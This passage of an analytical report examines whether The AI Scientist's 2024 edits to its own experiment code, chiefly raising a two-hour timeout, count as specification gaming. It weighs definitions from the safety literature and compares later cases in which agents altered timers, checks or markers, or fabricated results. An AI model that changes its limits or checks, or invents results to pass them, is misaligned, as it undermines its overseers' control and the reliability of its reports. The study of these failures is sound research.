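The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is relevant because that model was one of the four used in The AI Scientist, though the comparison used a version from October 2024, after the edits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also judged the comparison, so it graded its own behaviour as well as the other models'. Even if the ranking is right, it would be a mistake to assume that the models of 2024 behaved like o3.

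### What the later records add

| Case | Rule that applied | Reported frequency | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist's timeout edit | None in the published prompt | "In some cases" | A screenshot that matches no released log |
| o3 on the training script | A ban on copying, in some versions | 10 of 10 runs, or 3 of 10 after a warning | The prompts, the task and the judge's code |
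| Darwin Gödel Machine | An explicit instruction to keep the markers | "In some cases" | The system's code and a picture of one example |
| AI CUDA Engineer | The output had to be correct | "In a number of cases" | About 30,000 kernels |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip | A list of banned actions that did not include submitting forms | One run | The wording of the tip and the police's account |

The later records describe the agents' instructions much more clearly than how often the agents altered timers, checks or limits. Sakana AI's public statements about its two newer systems are as vague about numbers as the 2024 paper was. Only the o3 test gives a rate, because the engineer set out to measure one.

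To follow up on the o3 test, the engineer changed the prompt to see whether o3's behaviour changed, rather than asking o3 for its reasons. Two of the changes added a single sentence, and two rewrote the whole prompt.

Dharna and colleagues describe a similar follow-up by the developers of ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles. One language model wrote puzzles that were supposed to require particular skills, and another labelled each puzzle with the skills it needed. In one experiment, the first model began adding comments that listed skills the code did not use, and the second model included those skills in its labels. Dharna and colleagues call this lying, but the first model had been asked for those skills and may only have been repeating the request. The developers traced the false labels to the comments without having to settle that question. They then hid the comments from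 the second model, so it had to base its labels on the code itself.

A comparable test of the timeout edit would require fairly few resources. Researchers could repeatedly give the original pipeline an experiment that needs three hours, with and without a statement in the prompt that the two-hour limit is fixed. They could count how often the model shortens the experiment and how often it tries to raise the limit. The developers do not mention such a test in their accounts of the 2024 edits.

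## Whether the edits count as specification gaming

A test of that kind would measure how often the model raises the limit, but not whether doing so counts as specification gaming. That depends on the definition, and researchers have defined specification gaming and the related term reward hacking in several ways. The relaunch edit, the checkpoints and the missing folder are fairly easy to classify under most of these definitions, but the timeout edit is harder. If it worked, it partly fits the broad definitions. If the harness still stopped the run after two hours, the edit was at most an attempt at gaming, and even calling it an attempt makes a claim about what the model was trying to do.

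### The main definitions

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking anything. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the specification, so an agent that exploits a simulator bug is also gaming the specification.

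*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) covers accidents, a broader category than specification gaming, in which a designer has a task in mind and the system does something harmful and unexpected. The paper sorts accidents by what went wrong. In reward hacking, the objective has an easy solution that scores well but defeats its purpose, as when a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes. In a negative side effect, the objective leaves out something the designer cares about, as when a robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to move a box. In other accidents, the objective is fine but the system acts on false beliefs, perhaps because of poor training data. Under these categories, an unwanted edit can be a safety problem without being specification gaming.

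The collection by Lehman and colleagues, which the developers cited in 2024, includes the rule of thumb "you get what you select for". In one of its stories, GenProg, a program that repairs software by evolution, had to make another program's output match a file of correct answers. It passed the test by deleting the file.

### Five questions

The definitions and examples suggest five questions to ask about an edit:

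- Was there an objective that it satisfied to the letter?
- Did it work?
- Had anyone stated the constraint?
- Did the system treat it as a constraint?
- Had training or selection favoured edits like this?

GenProg's deletion is a clear case of gaming even though evolutionary search has no concept of rules, so a system can game a specification without understanding that it is doing so. Dharna and colleagues make the same point about agents that learned to play the dungeon game NetHack. Many of them stayed near the entrance killing monsters for points instead of trying to win, but they "did not know that this behavior was undesirable".

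An agent can game a specification without breaking any stated rule. If a rule is part of the specification, an agent that breaks it has disobeyed the specification rather than satisfied it to the letter. The Lego arm had broken no stated rule, and most of the classic examples are similar. An agent that ignores a ban in its instructions can still be gaming a score, if the score does not depend on the ban. The prompt did not mention the timeout, which is good reason to think the AI Scientist did not disobey it, but this does not show that the edits weren't gaming.

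Definitions of reward hacking depend much more on training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines it as gaining high reward by exploiting flaws in how the designer specified it. Krakovna and colleagues also tie specification gaming to rewards in most of their examples, but they compare it to a student who copies homework to get a good mark, which involves no machine learning.

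Applied to the four edits, the questions have these answers:

| | Timeout edit | Relaunch edit | Checkpoint at every step | Creating the missing folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective satisfied to the letter? | Only if the run then finished | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Did it work? | Unknown, and doubtful if the harness had its own limit | No | It saved the files, at great cost | Yes |
| Constraint stated? | Not in the prompt, but the error message gave the limit | No | No | There was none |
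| Treated as a constraint? | As a technical fault | No sign of it | No sign of it | Does not apply |
| Favoured by training or selection? | Training unknown; the repair loop would have kept it if it worked | Training unknown; the loop would not have kept it | Unknown | The loop kept it |

No score rewarded an edit, but the repair loop weakly selected for any edit that made a script finish, whether or not the developers would have liked it. With so few attempts, this pressure was tiny compared with that of thousands of rounds of evolution or reinforcement learning.

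### The timeout edit if it worked

Suppose the script contained the only time limit. Raising it would have let the experiment finish and literally satisfied a request to fix the error. Krakovna and colleagues point out that every specification is physically stored somewhere, such as in a computer file, where an agent may be able to change it. A limit inside experiment.py would be a simple example, since the model had to edit that file to do its job.

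The other half of their definition, failing to achieve the intended outcome, fits less well. In the Lego case, the intended outcome never happened. Dharna and colleagues retell another famous case, in which an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same targets and scored on average about 20% more than human players without finishing the course. If the timeout edit had worked, The AI Scientist would have finished its experiment late, and the developers would have had a real result and a larger computing bill. Whether this counts as failing to achieve the intended outcome depends on whether "within two hours" was part of that outcome or just a limit on its cost.

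*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) offers a more exact test. It distinguishes a proxy reward, which the system optimises, from the true reward, which the designer cares about. The proxy is unhackable if increasing the expected proxy reward can never decrease the expected true reward. Hacking therefore requires a change in behaviour that increases the expected proxy reward and decreases the expected true reward.

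The experiment stage had no reward in this sense, but its pass-or-fail check can stand in for one. The proxy is 1 if the script finishes and 0 if it does not. Suppose a finished experiment is worth ten hours of computing to the developers, so that its true value is ten minus the number of hours used. As in the earlier illustration, the experiment needs three hours and has timed out once, after two.

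| What the model does next | Proxy | Total hours | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Shortens the experiment | 1 | just under 4 | about 6 |
| Raises the script's limit, with no limit in the harness | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Raises the script's limit, with a two-hour limit in the harness | 0 | 8 | −8 |

An edit that works raises both the proxy and the true value compared with giving up, so it is not a hack. It would be a hack only if the developers valued the finished experiment less than the three extra hours. That is unlikely because the experiments cost so little, although the developers may have had other reasons for the limit, such as keeping processors free. The edit has a slightly lower true value than shortening the experiment, so it is a worse solution, but its proxy score is the same rather than higher.

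A script could also hack this proxy by writing made-up results and exiting immediately. It would score 1 and might lead to a false paper, which is worse than no paper. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can adopt any policy, including random ones, a proxy for a true reward is unhackable only when one of the two is constant. Almost any check the developers could have written would therefore have had a similar weakness.

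The AI Scientist came closer to specification gaming when an early writing prompt led it to invent tables of results. The papers contained what the prompt required, but the tables were worthless. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives falsifying data as a hypothetical example of how a system could game a reward for novel findings. The invented tables might have been ordinary hallucination, since nobody was rewarding the model for them, but they match the wording of Krakovna and colleagues' definition better than any of the four edits.

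### The timeout edit if it failed

If the harness also had a two-hour limit, the edit achieved neither the literal objective nor the intended one. Specification gaming in the strict sense requires satisfying the literal objective, so a failed edit doesn't qualify. A person could still call it attempted gaming, but that depends on what the model was trying to do. GenProg's deletion worked, so it counts as gaming without any claim about intentions. A failed timeout edit counts only if the model was trying to get past a limit that it recognised as a limit on its behaviour. The evidence is weakest on this point, consisting only of a few words in a screenshot that describe the timeout as an issue to address.

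*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, which exploits a badly specified reward, from reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. In The AI Scientist, the closest equivalent of that process was the harness, which determined whether a run had succeeded. Changing the harness's timer would have resembled tampering, but changing a number in experiment.py did not if the harness used its own timer.

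### The relaunch and the checkpoints

The relaunch edit is not specification gaming under any of these definitions, because it did not help the script finish or exploit a gap in a score. The model probably added the call by mistake, not understanding that the harness would start each experiment. This puts the edit close to Amodei and colleagues' accidents from false beliefs.

In specification gaming, an agent exploits what an instruction literally says. The edit followed the letter of the prompt in one sense, because the prompt said that the command would run and the edit made it run. But the model seems to have misread the literal meaning, since the prompt's "we" did not include the model.

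The checkpoints fit better under negative side effects. The prompt did not mention disk space. Amodei and colleagues suggest that in such cases the designer usually really wants the system to do the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". Most programmers would count leaving some room on the disk as one of these constraints.

In Amodei and colleagues' example, though, knocking over the vase helps the robot do its task. Saving a checkpoint at every step would have helped only if the experiment needed the checkpoints. It might have needed them if it studied how a network changes during training, which is roughly what the grokking template was for, but the developers do not say which template the run used. If the checkpoints served no purpose, the edit was simply wasteful, and describing it does not require a term from AI safety.

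One remedy that Amodei and colleagues discuss is to give an agent a limited budget for its effects on the environment. They found such a budget hard to define in general, because somebody has to decide what counts as a change. It is easy to define for the checkpoints, because a disk quota is enough.

### The folder that nobody asked for

The missing output folder in the grokking template is the best test of these labels. The model was just as free to edit the code and had the same kind of error to fix, but this time the developers were pleased with the fix.

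Lu and colleagues report 104 completed grokking papers. If the folder was missing throughout, the model made the repair in at least that many projects, compared with a single relaunch. A run that failed to fix the error would probably not have produced a paper, so the count doesn't show how reliably the model made the repair. But it suggests that uninvited repairs were a normal part of how the system worked, and that the developers relied on them without realising it.

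The model may have approached the timeout in the same way, as something that had stopped the script and could be removed by changing the code. If so, only the developers' wishes made one edit helpful and the other a possible case of gaming. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own category. They place undesirable tricks and brilliant new solutions on a single spectrum and write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them".

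Two stories that Dharna and colleagues collected show how much the researchers' reaction affects whether behavior counts as specification gaming. The physicist Mario Krenn let an algorithm design quantum optics experiments, with resources that he thought would allow at most nine dimensions of entanglement. It found a design with ten, and Krenn said it had overcome "the limit that I imposed". The limit was only his mistaken belief about what was possible, so exceeding it was a discovery. In the other story, researchers trained a simulated humanoid to walk. The usual set-up ends a trial when the robot's torso drops too low, partly to save computing time, which is also a plausible purpose of The AI Scientist's timeout. The researchers removed this cutoff themselves because they were curious about unusual movements, and the robot learned to glide on its hips with its feet barely touching the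 ground.

Judging edits by their outcome is a reasonable way to decide which ones to keep, but a poor way to predict what a system will do next. A developer who counted only the unwelcome edits would miss all the times the same habit was useful, and would be surprised when the habit affected something important.

The comparison with the missing folder makes the timeout edit look less sinister, but does not make it an equally good repair. Somebody probably chose the limit of exactly 7,200 seconds, whereas nobody leaves out a folder in order to stop an experiment, and the model could have noticed that difference.

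### The case for calling it gaming

The strongest argument for calling the edits specification gaming applies only to the timeout edit. The model received a message from the harness that the run had exceeded a limit. It could have shortened the experiment, but it tried to change the limit instead. Neither of the two fixes it proposed in the screenshot would necessarily have reduced the amount of computing. On this view, the task was to produce a finished run under the conditions the developers had set, and the model tried to change those conditions.

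The argument assumes that the time limit was part of the task rather than the code. Krakovna and colleagues' broad use of "specification", which covers the environment as well as the reward, supports this. But the model had only been told to work on the code, where a timer looks much like any other setting. Even if the developers considered the limit part of the task, that would not necessarily be clear from the code.

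It also assumes that finishing the run was the objective, but the task in the prompt was to run a series of experiments to test an idea. If finishing were the only objective, deleting the training loop would have worked better than raising the timeout, since the run would have ended in seconds. The model apparently tried to keep the experiment intact, which is some evidence that it was pursuing the research task, though perhaps it just did not come up with the alternative.

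### The case for calling it faulty automation

The counterargument is that the developers set up an unreliable system, and it behaved unreliably. The prompt was ambiguous, no rule prohibited changing the timeout, the harness sent the model an error to fix, and the fix probably failed. A careless programmer might have made the same edits, and they would not have drawn attention.

The ambiguity in the prompt explains the relaunch edit but not the time-limit edits, because the confusing sentences are only about running a command. The absence of a rule is normal in specification gaming. The request to fix an error explains why the model changed something, but it would explain GenProg's deletion of the answer file equally well.

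More generally, gaming nearly always involves a fault in the set-up, so the argument is wrong to treat faulty automation and gaming as alternatives. Krakovna and colleagues attribute gaming to a badly specified task, not a flaw in the learning algorithm. The researchers who rewarded the height of a block's bottom face had also made a mistake. Amodei and colleagues considered the objection that such cases only reflect individual designers' incompetence. They replied that the cases have general causes, such as the difficulty of measuring what a designer really wants, so better designers would not eliminate the problem.

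The strongest argument against calling the timeout edit specification gaming is that it may have failed. If the model changed the wrong number and the experiment timed out again, the edit is mainly evidence that the model misunderstood the system it was working in, whereas an edit that defeated the check would be evidence that the check was exploitable. The timeout edit would then be an accident caused by a false belief, like the relaunch. But nobody has shown which limits were in place when the model made the edit, so it isn't established that the edit failed.

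### When motive does not matter

Some readers think this discussion misses the point. Someone who sets a two-hour limit wants programs to stop after two hours, and a program that carries on costs the same whether the model was scheming, careless or confused. Amodei and colleagues' concept of an accident fits this view because it depends on the designer's intentions and the harm, not on the system's motives. The relaunch and the checkpoints were accidents in this sense, and so was the timeout edit if it wasted a meaningful amount of computing.

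The view is right about who should be held responsible for the damage and about the need for enforceable limits, but it is less helpful for deciding whether the edits count as specification gaming. A script with an accidental infinite loop would also run past two hours if nothing stopped it, and people don't call that specification gaming. If every overrun counts, the term no longer distinguishes systems that exploit their instructions from systems that malfunction.

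It also assumes that the model got past the limit. If the harness stopped every run on time, the loss came from repeating a hopeless experiment, and the owner might reasonably be more annoyed about the wasted runs than about the attempt to get more time.

Motive matters again when the owner has to predict how the system will treat a different limit. A model that thinks the timer is an arbitrary default may respect a disk quota if someone explains the quota's purpose, while a model that sees the quota as an obstacle may look for a way around it. Amodei and colleagues suggest planting vulnerabilities that a well-behaved agent would leave alone and watching whether the agent being tested uses them. A simple version would be a timer in experiment.py with a comment saying that the team needs the processors after two hours. If the model raised that limit, its edit could no longer be excused on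 the grounds that the timer looked like any other setting.

### How researchers have catalogued it

Victoria Krakovna co-wrote both the 2020 definition and the collection by Dharna and colleagues, which discusses the episode. Dharna and colleagues use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms. They separate cases where the reward was flawed from cases where the environment failed to enforce a constraint, often based on how the problem was fixed. In one case, agents learning to fight battles in StarCraft II left the area where they had control, and the game's own competent AI took over and fought for them. The researchers changed how the boundary worked, so the case is listed under weak environments. Dharna and colleagues say it would have been listed under flawed rewards if the researchers had changed the reward to penalise leaving.

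By this method, the timeout edit would go under weak environments, because the obvious fix is to enforce the limit from outside the script. Dharna and colleagues instead put it in a later chapter about AI in science. That doesn't mean they reject the label, since they describe their categories as "somewhat overlapping" and the same chapter includes Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which was clearly gaming its evaluator. At the end of the chapter, they cite The AI Scientist in warning that an optimiser may "game its objectives by exploiting research infrastructure".

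The warning based on these edits does not identify the objective that The AI Scientist gamed, or what was doing the optimising. "Optimiser" is an accurate word for FunSearch, but much less so for a fixed language model with a few chances to repair a script. The warning may well be correct about future systems that developers train on research tasks, but the 2024 edits are a weak example of the problem.

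Anyone can submit examples to Krakovna's public list of specification gaming, so an entry for The AI Scientist would not settle the matter, and the list's standard for inclusion is more useful. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the 2018 post that introduced the list, calls the category "somewhat vague" but restricts it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". The relaunch and the checkpoints fall well short of this standard. The timeout edit might meet it if it got around the only limit there was, but an edit that would have produced a genuine experiment is hard to call "clearly" a hack.

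### Instrumental convergence is a further claim

Even if the timeout edit was specification gaming, that would not make it an example of instrumental convergence. The boat that circled for points gamed its score, but it did not gather resources useful for other goals. Conversely, an agent could seek more computing time for almost any project by asking for it, without gaming anything.

The further claim would require evidence that the model sought time because time was useful to it, and that it did so across tasks with different goals. A single reaction to an error message shows neither. The evidence would be stronger if the model had raised limits before any run timed out, or had taken much more time than an experiment needed.

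The screenshot is weak evidence for the opposite view. The model doubled the limit from two hours to four, when it could as easily have set it to a thousand hours or deleted the check. Lu and colleagues call the extensions arbitrary, and the choice of four hours may have been, but it was a modest increase and looks like a guess at how long the experiment would take.
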